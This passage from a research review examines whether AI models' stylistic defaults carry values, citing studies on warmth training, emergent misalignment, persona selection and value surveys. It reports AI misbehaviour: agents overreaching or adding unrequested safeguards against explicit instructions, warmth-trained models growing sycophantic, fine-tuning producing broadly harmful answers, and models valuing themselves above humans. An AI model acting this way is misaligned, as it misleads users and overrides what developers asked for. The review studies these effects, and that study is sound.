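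In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month and reported that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted each community's norms and enforced them on others. An earlier study summarised in *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents had formed communities around themes such as philosophy, travel and their own identity. By contrast, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found "interaction without influence". Agents ignored community feedback, no lasting leaders appeared, and what an agent wrote seemed to depend on its underlying model or initial prompt.

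The two accounts may be partly compatible. If a community attracts agents with similar models and prompts, its posts will look alike even if no agent has learned anything from another. To show that a norm exists, researchers would need to see agents change their behaviour after joining. The site also supplied the communities, and the models had presumably been trained on many similar human discussions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) also acknowledges a continuing debate about how many Moltbook accounts are agents and how much people take part. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents create customs unprompted.

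### A way of working or a value

These habits favour orderly presentation, producing output over waiting, taking initiative over asking, and doing a larger job over a smaller one. People value all of these in some workplaces. But a sensible worker drops a method when it stops serving its purpose. A habit starts to look like a stable preference if the model continues it after it has become useless or somebody has ruled it out.

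By this standard, Claude Code's overreach in the tests by Qu and colleagues looks like a poor guess about what the user would allow, since the overreach stopped when the request stated the limits. Tang and colleagues report less favourable cases, attributing 2.4% of their episodes to a default that overrode an explicit instruction. For example, developers asked for a minimal script and the agent added checks that the data had already passed. Whatever caused the habit, an agent that keeps adding safeguards after such a request puts thoroughness ahead of the simplicity the developer asked for.

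GPT-5's projects are harder to classify. Nobody needed them, so the model may favour productivity for its own sake, or it may have kept working because it was told to explore and had no way to end the run. Szeider's experiment would be more informative if the planning template were replaced with a blank note and the agent were told that it may stop at any time and that nobody will read the results. If GPT-5 kept building under those conditions while other models stopped, following instructions would no longer be a good explanation.

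Even a working habit can favour some people's interests over others'. Extra work looks impressive to whoever judges the result on the day, but the owner has to check and maintain it. The baker who asked about her slow page might be pleased that it now loads quickly. But if she had kept the photographs large because customers order cakes from them, the agent put speed ahead of her sales by shrinking them, and she may not notice until orders fall.

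## Whether style can be separated from values

A sceptic could agree that shrinking the baker's photographs affects her sales and still say that most defaults are only style. On this view, a model's headings, fonts and friendly tone are like an accent. An accent shows where somebody grew up but not what they think is good, and losing it doesn't change their opinions. The sceptic has three good arguments: post-training mostly changes the surface of what a model writes, a one-sentence instruction removes most defaults, and many defaults are accidents.

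### What post-training changes

The best-known version of the first argument is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, their word for the later training, then teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people, or roughly, which kind of text to produce out of the many it can already write.

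To test this, they trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 example answers, all in the style of a helpful assistant, and used no reward model. People compared its answers with GPT-4's on 300 requests and judged them equal or better 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%. Only 13 of the examples showed the model how to turn down a harmful request, yet it answered 80% of 30 sensitive requests safely.

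Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared chat models with their base models token by token. They had a chat model answer 1,000 requests and checked which token its base model would have written at each point, given the same preceding text. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens were ones the base model would have been unlikely to write, and many of these were words like "Hello", "However" and "Remember". Lin and colleagues then got base models to match some chat models without further training, using only a system prompt and three example answers.

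But the tokens that changed most often also include "sorry" and "cannot", which Lin and colleagues count as stylistic. If somebody asks a coding agent to steal a rival bakery's customer list, changing two tokens, from "Here is" to "I cannot", turns agreement into refusal. The percentages also understate the change, because the base model is always given what the chat model has already written. Once a reply has begun with "I cannot", a base model will probably continue the refusal without further training. In a 200-token answer, 5% means ten places where the chat model produced a token that the base model probably wouldn't have produced.

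Later studies have confirmed part of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that models pick up the style and format of a task from about 100 examples, while their reasoning keeps improving with more examples. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small model similarly learned the form from example answers and improved its reasoning through later training on rewards. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave a base model only the superficial part of what its chat version had learned. This was enough to make it safe and stop it producing toxic language, but it still did worse than the chat version on mathematics and factual questions.

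That last result weakens the sceptic's case, because refusing to help with harm is one of the clearest values a chatbot expresses, and it turns out to belong to the superficial part. "Superficial" in this research means easy to add to a model that already has the knowledge, not unimportant.

The hypothesis also separates knowledge from format, and values don't clearly belong to either. A base model can already write both a considerate reply and a contemptuous one, so any values would show in which one it tends to produce. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that terms like "knowledge" and "formats" had been too vague to test, and instead measures how long a program must be to get good performance from a model. Post-training makes that program far shorter. It therefore changes what is easiest to get from the model, and a default is what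 people get when they ask in the easiest way.

### What one sentence can undo

The second argument is that a real value should be harder to remove than a default usually is. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence on how much a short instruction can do in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. They chose 15 values, including honesty, empathy, humour and justice, and for each value they collected pairs of answers, only one of which expressed it. They then trained eight open models to prefer that answer, told them in a system prompt to express the value, or did both. Each version responded to 6,360 requests about political issues, and another model labelled the values in the responses.

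In the three models that had been through full post-training, a given value appeared in about 3% of responses at first. The extra training, on hundreds or thousands of examples, raised this to about 4%, while the system prompt raised it to between 16% and 54%, depending on the model.

The ease of this change supports the sceptic's view, but the instruction brought out honesty, empathy and justice. If being easy to change proved that something was only style, honesty would be only style too. Similarly, a polite shop assistant may drop the formalities as soon as a regular customer asks, but they were still a way of showing respect.

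In the same experiment, the system prompt had almost no effect on the base models. They expressed the value in 1% to 2% of responses with or without it. So a model's tendency to change its manner on request comes from post-training.

### Habits nobody intended

The third argument is based on habits like ChatGPT's goblins, which OpenAI never wanted. Emotional language may be another example. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's research blog, reports that Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests and joy when they fix a difficult bug. The three researchers know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward this.

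Developers don't intend such habits, but these habits can still be connected to the rest of a model's behaviour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sometimes produced panicky text while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

### How and what

All three arguments assume that we can tell style from content. In "The Status of Style" (1975), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman found many faults with the usual formula that content is what somebody says and style is how they say it. He argued that two ways of saying something rarely have exactly the same meaning. Buildings and most instrumental music have a style but don't say anything. And the choice of what to say can be part of a style, as when one historian writes mainly about battles and another about social change.

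Goodman also distinguished style from mere habit. For him, a feature belongs to a style if it is characteristic of an author, period, place or school and contributes to what the work says, expresses or shows. An author might happen to write an unusual number of sentences whose second word starts with a consonant, but no reader would call that her style.

The baker's site has features of each kind. If a model opens every small shop's page with a story about the founder's grandmother, the opening is clearly part of its style, but it is also a claim about what customers should know first, and the story may be false. Two-space indentation is a regular habit that adds nothing to the page's meaning, so Goodman might not count it as style at all. His account doesn't abolish the distinction, since changing a price list from green to blue leaves the prices the same. But on his account, calling a feature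 style doesn't settle whether it carries a value.

A more useful approach is the experiment suggested earlier: change one thing, in this case how a model writes, and see what else changes.

### Warmer answers and more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) ran this experiment on tone in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, where sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer tone, telling it to keep the exact meaning and facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewrites, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. Then they asked each model questions about general knowledge, common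 misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with checkable answers.

The warm versions made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, and the warm versions' error rate was higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 4.9 on general knowledge and 7.43 on average. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above all of these averages.) The average gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

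Suppose a baker tells an assistant that she has had an awful week and that she thinks her wheat sourdough is safe for people with coeliac disease. It isn't safe, but these results suggest that a warmer assistant would be more likely to agree with her, and she could repeat the mistake on her website.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 6.99 points. They refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training hadn't simply weakened their safeguards. Fine-tuning in general wasn't the cause either. When the researchers rewrote the same responses in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on them, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.

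The warm versions also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model. They seem to have kept their knowledge but become less likely to use it when that meant contradicting somebody. This looks more like a shift in priorities, from honesty towards comfort, than a loss of ability.

The sceptic's best response is that warmth was never purely a matter of style. Ibrahim and colleagues define it by whether users infer good intentions from the text, and their warm style includes validating language. "You're right to worry" is warm in tone, but it also asserts that the user is right. GPT-4o may have softened some corrections when rewriting the responses, despite its instructions, and the researchers compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten responses with the originals. They also acknowledge that the warm and cold versions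 may differ in more than warmth. But a sceptic who argues this concedes much of their position. If a careful attempt to change only the tone of 3,667 answers also changed their content, developers who adjust a chatbot's personality can't assume that they will do any better.

### Unpopular tastes

A preference in music or architecture seems further from ethics than warmth does. Woodruff's research note *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested whether it is. In emergent misalignment, which researchers had found earlier, a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as code with security holes, begins to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Woodruff noticed that such models, when asked about art, music or atmosphere, also tended to favour things that most people dislike. Woodruff then trained models on these tastes alone to see whether misalignment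 would follow.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples in which a user asked an open question about aesthetics and the assistant named an unpopular favourite. Claude Sonnet 4 generated many of the preferences, and the instructions for producing the data included nothing about harm or misbehaviour. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the questions from the original research on emergent misalignment. The effect also appeared in an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

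Chatbots usually avoid having favourites, so training on any strong opinions might cause misalignment. To test this, Woodruff made a second dataset of popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, and found notably less misalignment. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the assistant explained them at greater length or expressed them more mildly, so neither bluntness nor brevity explains the result.

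These controls are good evidence that unpopularity mattered, but they don't show why. One reader suggested that the model had learned to be edgy. Someone who names a widely mocked band with a smirk wants a reaction, and may want one on other subjects too, while someone who admits with embarrassment to liking the band probably just likes it. Another reader pointed out that a model that had only learned to give unpopular answers might look misaligned, since the theory that the Earth is flat is unpopular, as are accordion polka remixes. This can't easily explain all the answers, because some of the standard questions are requests for practical advice, and dangerous advice counts as misaligned.

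A third reader fine-tuned a model on crude but harmless material and reported that this also caused misalignment. If so, bad taste has no special connection with bad conduct, and many departures from how a polite assistant writes could have a similar effect. That would weaken the claim about aesthetics, and it would weaken even more the idea that a developer can change only a model's manner.

### From values back to style

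The experiment by Arora and colleagues also tested the reverse, changing a value and looking for changes in manner. Some side effects were unsurprising. Models that had learned to express justice also expressed fairness, and those that had learned creativity expressed innovation. But all 15 versions, including the ones for privacy and legality, used more empathetic and validating language than the originals. Learning empathy, honesty or legality also made the models refuse harmful requests more often. Violence and deception made them refuse less often, and creativity, which sounds harmless, reduced refusals more than either.

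Arora and colleagues measured these side effects in models that had both the training and the system prompt. The training alone hardly changed how often post-trained models expressed a value, so the system prompt may also have caused many of the side effects. The labels are also imperfect. Human annotators confirmed them 77% of the time on average, but only 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues think this is because people expect every chatbot to be empathetic and mention it only when one is especially so, which would mean that a value can be hard to notice when it is the default.

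The study's results on accuracy also differ from those of the warmth study. Inducing values had little effect on the models' benchmark scores, and two of the three fully post-trained models improved slightly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In the warmth study, errors on the same test rose by 8.4 points. The two teams used different training data and methods, and Arora and colleagues' figures are averages over all 15 values, so gains from honesty could hide a loss from empathy. But their result is a reason not to assume that making a model friendlier always makes it less accurate.

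Length is a more ordinary part of style, and users often ask to change it. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied whether a model favours the same values in short and long answers, using 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. For short answers, the model chose an action, and the researchers inferred its preferences from the values on each side. For long answers, it gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important first, and they used the order to infer its preferences.

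The correlation between the two was weak for all five families of small open models. This may be because a choice and an ordered list measure different things, but preferences inferred from lists of five arguments also agreed only weakly with those from longer lists, even though the method was the same. Preferences from lists of 10 and 20 agreed better with each other, especially on the everyday dilemmas.

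Either side can cite this result. If asking for a shorter answer changes which values come first, then length affects more than presentation. But the sceptic can reply that if the order changes so easily, there was no stable value for the style to carry. (Measured values are unstable in other ways too.) The first point matters more for somebody who relies on the answer, because they are most likely to read the considerations that the chosen length puts first.

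### What kind of author writes like this?

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model to explain why manner and conduct might change together. To predict text by many authors and characters, a model has to learn which traits tend to occur together. Post-training then refines one of those characters, the Assistant. On this account, a training example teaches a response and is also evidence about who the Assistant is, so training on it makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that response.

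In its simplest form, this works like Bayes' rule for updating probabilities:

P(author | answers) ∝ P(author) · P(answers | author)

Suppose one author in a hundred is a contrarian who names an unpopular favourite 60% of the time, while everybody else does so 10% of the time. One unpopular answer raises the chance that the author is a contrarian from 1% to about 6%, and three raise it to about 69%. If contrarians also tend to give shocking answers on other subjects, those answers become more likely too, even though none of the training examples contained one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar about warmth. People who want to comfort somebody often avoid contradicting them, so a model that learns to write like these people may learn to avoid contradicting people too.

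The best evidence for the account comes from experiments that keep the response the same and change what it implies about its author. A model trained on examples in which it adds security holes that nobody requested becomes broadly misaligned, but not if the user in those examples explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds also changed what it presented as fact. It began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states.

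Researchers also looked inside a misaligned version of GPT-4o and found a feature whose strength controlled much of the misbehaviour. It was also active when the model processed quotes from morally questionable characters, which suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened a type of character the model had already learned.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *the persona selection model* could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if training on such code had left the models friendly, supporters could have said that the models had correctly learned to write like well-meaning amateurs. A co-author of the post replied that the code in the experiment looked deliberately bad, and that the bird names had no such alternative reading. The commenter partly accepted the second point.

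The objection is fair, as the invented numbers above show. If ordinary people named unpopular favourites 40% of the time instead of 10%, three such answers would raise the probability of a contrarian to only about 3%. Until somebody measures how traits occur together in the training data, people can easily choose numbers that fit the result. Predictions published before an experiment would be much more convincing. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict Bayesian version is probably too strong, and they don't know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

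### How far the experiments reach

The sceptic can reply that nobody trains a commercial chatbot like this. Woodruff's data contained only strange tastes, and Ibrahim and colleagues trained on warm answers without also rewarding correct ones. Ordinary post-training mixes many kinds of examples, and those that reward accuracy should counteract whatever the friendly ones imply. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that companies may use more sophisticated methods. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement from people such as skilled therapists, though they don't know whether either would work.

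This reply limits the conclusion, but there are reasons not to rely on it too much. The models in both studies had already been through ordinary post-training, which didn't protect them. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, without fine-tuning, also reduced accuracy, though the drop was smaller and less consistent. Companies that make companion apps often customise an existing model with simple fine-tuning like that in the study. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT's personality because it made the model too sycophantic.

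The sceptic can also point to changes of style that did little or no harm. Rewriting the same answers in a cold tone left the models about as accurate as before, or more so. Popular tastes caused much less trouble than unpopular ones. These results refute the claim that every style brings values with it. But they fit the persona explanation, because a brisk expert and a person who likes popular music are both common characters with no particular reputation for lying. The results for the cold models also cover only accuracy, and a curt answer might be worse for a grieving user in ways that a quiz doesn't measure.

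A deeper reply is that a correlation inside a model doesn't turn a style into a value. In films, people in white coats tend to know medicine, so a model trained to describe somebody in a white coat may give that character medical knowledge, but wearing the coat still isn't the same as knowing medicine. Similarly, if a model's representation of people connects unpopular music with cruelty, it doesn't follow that liking the music is cruel, and it would be unfair to judge a person as cruel for liking it.

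The sceptic's reply is right about what a style means, and it rules out the strongest reading of the experiments, that a friendly tone is itself a disregard for truth or that an ugly colour scheme is immoral. But the experiments do show that changing a model's style can change its values, at least in the models tested. A developer who changes a product's style therefore still has to test whether its advice has become worse.

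### Where the stylistic view fits best

The persona explanation also suggests which defaults are only style. If every kind of author uses a feature equally often, then by Bayes' rule, learning it doesn't change the probability of each kind of author. For example, careful and careless programmers both indent their code by two spaces, and honest and dishonest shops both have rounded buttons on their websites. A model could learn a different indentation or button shape without becoming a different character.

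Fonts and colours are probably close to this, as are ChatGPT's goblins. Purple gradients may be slightly more common on software start-ups' websites, so training a model to produce them could make the surrounding text sound a little more like a sales pitch. But the effect would presumably be small, and none of these experiments tested web design.

The view that style can be separated from values is less convincing for headings and length. Asking for a single paragraph instead of a list may change only the layout, but a two-sentence answer about allergens may have room for the rule but not the exceptions. The view is least convincing for warmth, flattery, confidence and refusals, because these all affect what the user ends up believing or is able to do, and people who differ in them often differ in other ways too.

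Even a default that is connected to nothing else can matter, as the missing photo descriptions do to the baker's blind customers.

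## Measuring the values in default answers

Without retraining a model, researchers can find out which values its ordinary answers express. They can give it survey questions written for people, make it choose between pairs of outcomes, or label the values in its conversations with people.

These methods measure different things. Researchers studying how much a model values honesty towards customers could survey the model, asking how justifiable it is for a shop to exaggerate, and compare its answer with those of people in Germany or Nigeria. They could use forced choices, pairing "A bakery admits that its bread may contain nuts" with hundreds of other outcomes, and check whether the model's choices are consistent. Or they could use labelled conversations to see what the model did when real bakers asked for advertising copy. Only the labelled conversations show what users get, but the results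 depend on what users ask and on what somebody, usually another model, counts as honesty. None of the three methods shows where a value came from or whose interests it serves.

### Labels on real conversations

For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which a good answer needed interpretation, not just facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and named the values in Claude's responses. Huang and colleagues defined a value as a normative consideration that appears to influence a response, a definition that implies nothing about the model's inner states. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't match its description and Claude suggests reshaping the role, Claude has expressed "personal agency".

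This produced 3,307 values, most of them rare. The common ones are what you would expect from an assistant. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Others were typical of particular subjects, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in answers to questions about controversial events.

Some of these values may belong more to the user than to Claude. The labelling instructions counted a value as Claude's if Claude endorsed it and helped the user to act on it, but helping someone act on a value doesn't necessarily express that value. In supportive conversations where the user had expressed a value, the same value appeared for both the user and Claude 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% when Claude strongly resisted.

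Using Claude to label Claude's answers is another weakness. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time, but it is easier to agree that "clarity" fits a clear answer than to choose the same label independently. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness. Other automatic labellers can do much worse. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) used one to detect ten basic human values, and its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was only 0.66 out of 1. It still detected a clear change when a one-line instruction told an older open model which value to express. The model's score rose from 0.57 to 0.83, which shows that a labeller can be unreliable about single answers and still detect a large average difference.

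Labels also miss what a model leaves out. A labeller can mark "accessibility" if the model mentions text descriptions for the bakery's photographs, but has nothing to mark if it doesn't.

### Four axes

A list of 3,307 values is too long for comparing models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reduced it to 339 broader values. Claude then marked whether each value was present in each of 309,815 newer conversations, drawn equally from three models and 20 languages. The researchers looked for values that tended to appear together. Warm answers were often also encouraging but less often rigorous, so warmth and rigor became the two ends of an axis.

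| Axis | Typical values at each end | Models furthest towards each end | Languages furthest towards each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Sonnet 4.6; Opus 4.7 | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigor | Encouragement; accuracy | Sonnet 4.6; Opus 4.7 | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance; compliance | Opus 4.7; Sonnet 4.6 | English; Arabic |
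| Candor or execution | Intellectual honesty; getting results | Opus 4.7; Opus 4.6 | Dutch; Indonesian |

Anthropic adjusted the results for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so mirroring is less of a problem than in the earlier study. But the four axes together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. Each axis also measures the balance between its two ends, so an answer that is both warm and rigorous would score near the middle, and so would one that is neither.

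The differences between models are small compared with the differences between conversations. Anthropic gives each model's average position in standard deviations (σ), which measure how widely individual conversations spread around the overall average. Opus 4.7 is 0.24σ towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14σ towards deference, so they are 0.38σ apart.

To see what this means for a user, pick one conversation with each model at random. If the scores are roughly normal and each model's conversations have a spread of 1σ, the difference between the two scores has an average of 0.38 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The probability that the Opus conversation is the more cautious one is therefore:

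P = Φ(0.38 / √2) ≈ Φ(0.27) ≈ 0.61

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. A user who compared single conversations would find Sonnet more cautious in about 39% of comparisons, compared with 50% if the models were equally cautious.

The gap becomes clearer over many conversations. With 50 from each model, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to 0.2, and the Opus average is the more cautious of the two about 97% of the time. A baker with one question probably wouldn't notice which model she had, but a business answering thousands of customers would give noticeably different advice overall depending on which model it used.

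The profiles also match earlier descriptions of the models. Users had said that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm when launching it. These impressions are informal, but the match makes it less likely that the axes are just a product of the labelling.

### The same business plan in Hindi and Russian

Claude's values varied most between languages on the axis from warmth to rigor. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They may form different impressions of how good the plan is because Claude expressed different values in its assessment.

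As a hypothetical example, suppose the plan is for a second bakery and underestimates the rent. The Hindi answer might praise the idea before mentioning the rent problem, while the Russian answer opens with the problem. Both owners would then get the warning they need. But the Hindi answer might instead omit the problem, and the average warmth score can't distinguish these cases. Researchers could check by submitting the plan many times in each language and having bilingual reviewers list the problems each answer mentions. There is some reason to expect the content to differ, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warmer made more factual mistakes.

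Part of the measured difference may also come from the languages themselves. Anthropic lists polite language among the signs of warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and a labeller could mistake ordinary courtesy for unusual warmth. The company doesn't know whether uneven training data caused the variation or how much of it is desirable. (How values should vary by culture is a separate question from how they do.)

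### Surveys and national averages

The World Values Survey asks people around the world about religion, politics, gender and morality. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, March 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 of the survey's questions, chosen because countries disagree strongly on them, with data from 90 nations. Claude's answers were most similar to Germany's, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by the Netherlands' and New Zealand's. The United States ranked 14th, and Libya ranked last.

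Pourdavood reports that on 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of the national averages. He describes these as positions that no human population holds.

This result is less strange than it sounds, because the study compares a single respondent with national averages. One question asks whether people would object to having drug addicts as neighbours, with answers scored 1 or 2. Claude gave the tolerant answer, a 2. The highest national average was 1.64, which means that 64% of respondents in that country gave the same answer as Claude. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude chose 10 out of 10. The highest national average was 9.02, which is possible only if at least half of the respondents there answered 9 or 10. Claude's answers therefore look more like those of a consistently liberal person than like views no human holds.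 Pourdavood accepts that the ends of the scales may exaggerate how extreme Claude appears.

The instructions to choose the option that best represented its view also affected how often Claude answered. Without them, it refused 44.4% of the time instead of 14.9%. When it did answer, its positions were almost the same as with the instructions, with a correlation of 0.98. So on many of these questions, Claude's default in the strict sense is to decline, and the survey records what it says when told to give an opinion.

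Few users ask a chatbot to complete a survey, so Pourdavood also turned each question into a request for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks how to respond to a son who has just come out as gay. Pourdavood then added a sentence saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries, such as Egypt, Japan or Sweden. This changed Claude's position in only about a quarter of the comparisons with survey data, and 60% of those changes were towards the views of the country named. Claude also scored the answers, though its scores closely matched those of a person who scored 40 of them.

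These results are compatible with Anthropic's finding that Claude's values vary by language. Pourdavood measured positions on contested issues, while the axes mostly measure how Claude helps. Naming a country is also a weaker signal than writing in its language. Pourdavood suspects that Claude's constitution is responsible for the positions, but tested no models from other companies and can't separate the constitution's effect from that of the training data.

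In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models from six companies two surveys about more basic beliefs. One survey has 18 items on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On average, the models scored lower than a sample of 5,171 adults on all four scales.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the same survey to Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. The pretrained model scored within the human range for describing the world as good, safe and alive, and the post-trained version scored significantly lower on all three. They suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm may describe the world as more dangerous. One pair of models is too little evidence to establish this, and the human sample was self-selected and mostly American.

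The other survey had 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, truth and morality. Telling a model it was a philosopher or a tax accountant barely affected its beliefs about whether the world is good or safe, but changed more of its answers to this survey. A 60-message conversation between two copies of the model changed the answers to both surveys. How stable a model seems therefore depends on what researchers ask and what came before the question.

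### The order of the options

Someone who thinks religion is very important will usually say so on a survey whether that option comes first or last. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether models are as consistent. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions from international surveys. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to answer with a number or the option's text.

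All five models changed some of their answers when the order of the options was reversed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. A model's values could therefore appear closer to Japan's or to Brazil's depending on the order of the options.

These models are old now, and newer ones may be steadier, but Pourdavood's repeated questions don't show that they are. Claude gave the same answer all five times to 40 of the 47 questions, with the same wording and order of options each time. This consistency rules out random variation as an explanation for the answers, but the format could still have affected them. Reversing the scales would be an easy way to test for that.

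### Advice about relationships

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, April 2026) tested four inexpensive models on real requests for advice, using 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum. It compared each response with the post's highest-voted comment of reasonable length. The models received only the text of the post, with no instructions, so their responses are defaults in the strict sense.

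The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, but they were much less likely to tell posters to leave. On an index of leave-versus-stay wording, the top comments scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. One poster's partner was monitoring her location and restricting her friendships. The top comment began, "This is textbook abuse. Leave," while a model suggested that she talk openly with him about how his behaviour made her feel.

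The models' failure to detect harm doesn't fully explain this. In the 891 cases where all four models put the post in a category that involved harm, their average score was still only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the comments. When none did, their average was 0.28.

van Nuenen also argues that the models are equally cautious however clear the situation is, because the gap was widest on the 153 posts where at least 70% of comments favoured leaving. The scores don't quite support this. On those posts, the top comments rose from 0.58 to 0.87, an increase of half. The models rose to between 0.34 and 0.57, an increase of 40% to 70% depending on the model. They did respond to clearer cases, roughly in proportion, but from a much lower starting point.

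Van Nuenen emphasises that the forum isn't a standard of good advice either. Its voting system rewards certainty, and commenters have heard only one side of the story. So the study shows that the models share a tendency to validate feelings and suggest talking where this community would recommend leaving, but it can't show that they are too cautious.

Prompting only partly changes this tendency. In a test on 500 posts, asking the models to reply like commenters on the forum closed 38% of the gap in recommendations to leave. But it widened another gap by 77%, because the models became even more likely to offer sympathy than to say explicitly that the poster was allowed to act. DeepSeek adopted the forum's bluntness easily, while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging.

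### Do a model's choices fit together?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) go much further than the survey studies, arguing that language models have coherent value systems, which become more coherent as the models get larger. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property", with each pair drawn from a set of 500 outcomes. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing "A" would cancel out.

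Mazeika and colleagues then looked for a utility function, a set of scores that would account for the choices. They gave each outcome a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

This is the same calculation as for the two Claude conversations, with outcomes in place of models. If the choices contradict one another, no set of scores will predict them well. For example, a model might prefer the parrot to the property rights, the property rights to a sum of money, and the money to the parrot. If a model chose at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like this. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

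A consistent ranking is good evidence that a model's choices aren't random, but it doesn't show that the model cares about the outcomes. A model that had only learned what people tend to prefer could also rank outcomes consistently. Mazeika and colleagues reply that the models do more than repeat biases from the training data. They report some preferences that developers presumably didn't want, including cases where models valued themselves above humans.

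Limiting a model to two answers may also make it appear to have preferences it lacks. In one such question, a model must choose between saving ten lives in the United States and ten in Nigeria. A model that regards the two as equal can't say so, and any slight tendency towards one answer counts as a preference. Khan and colleagues report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* didn't replicate when a model could choose indifference.

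Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a harder test of coherence. If you would rather have a decent bakery in your street than a bookshop, you should also prefer an excellent bakery to the same bookshop. The test works like this:

1. Take an outcome from *Utility Engineering* and write three worse and three better versions, which makes a ladder of seven.
2. Check that the order of the seven is clear. (Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 helped to reduce 146 ladders to 100.)
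3. Have the model choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair.
4. Count how often the ladder's winning rate against an outcome rises or stays level all the way up, with no drop at any step.

Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the ladder comparisons passed on average. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. So they could tell which version was better, but their choices between those versions and other outcomes didn't consistently reflect that difference.

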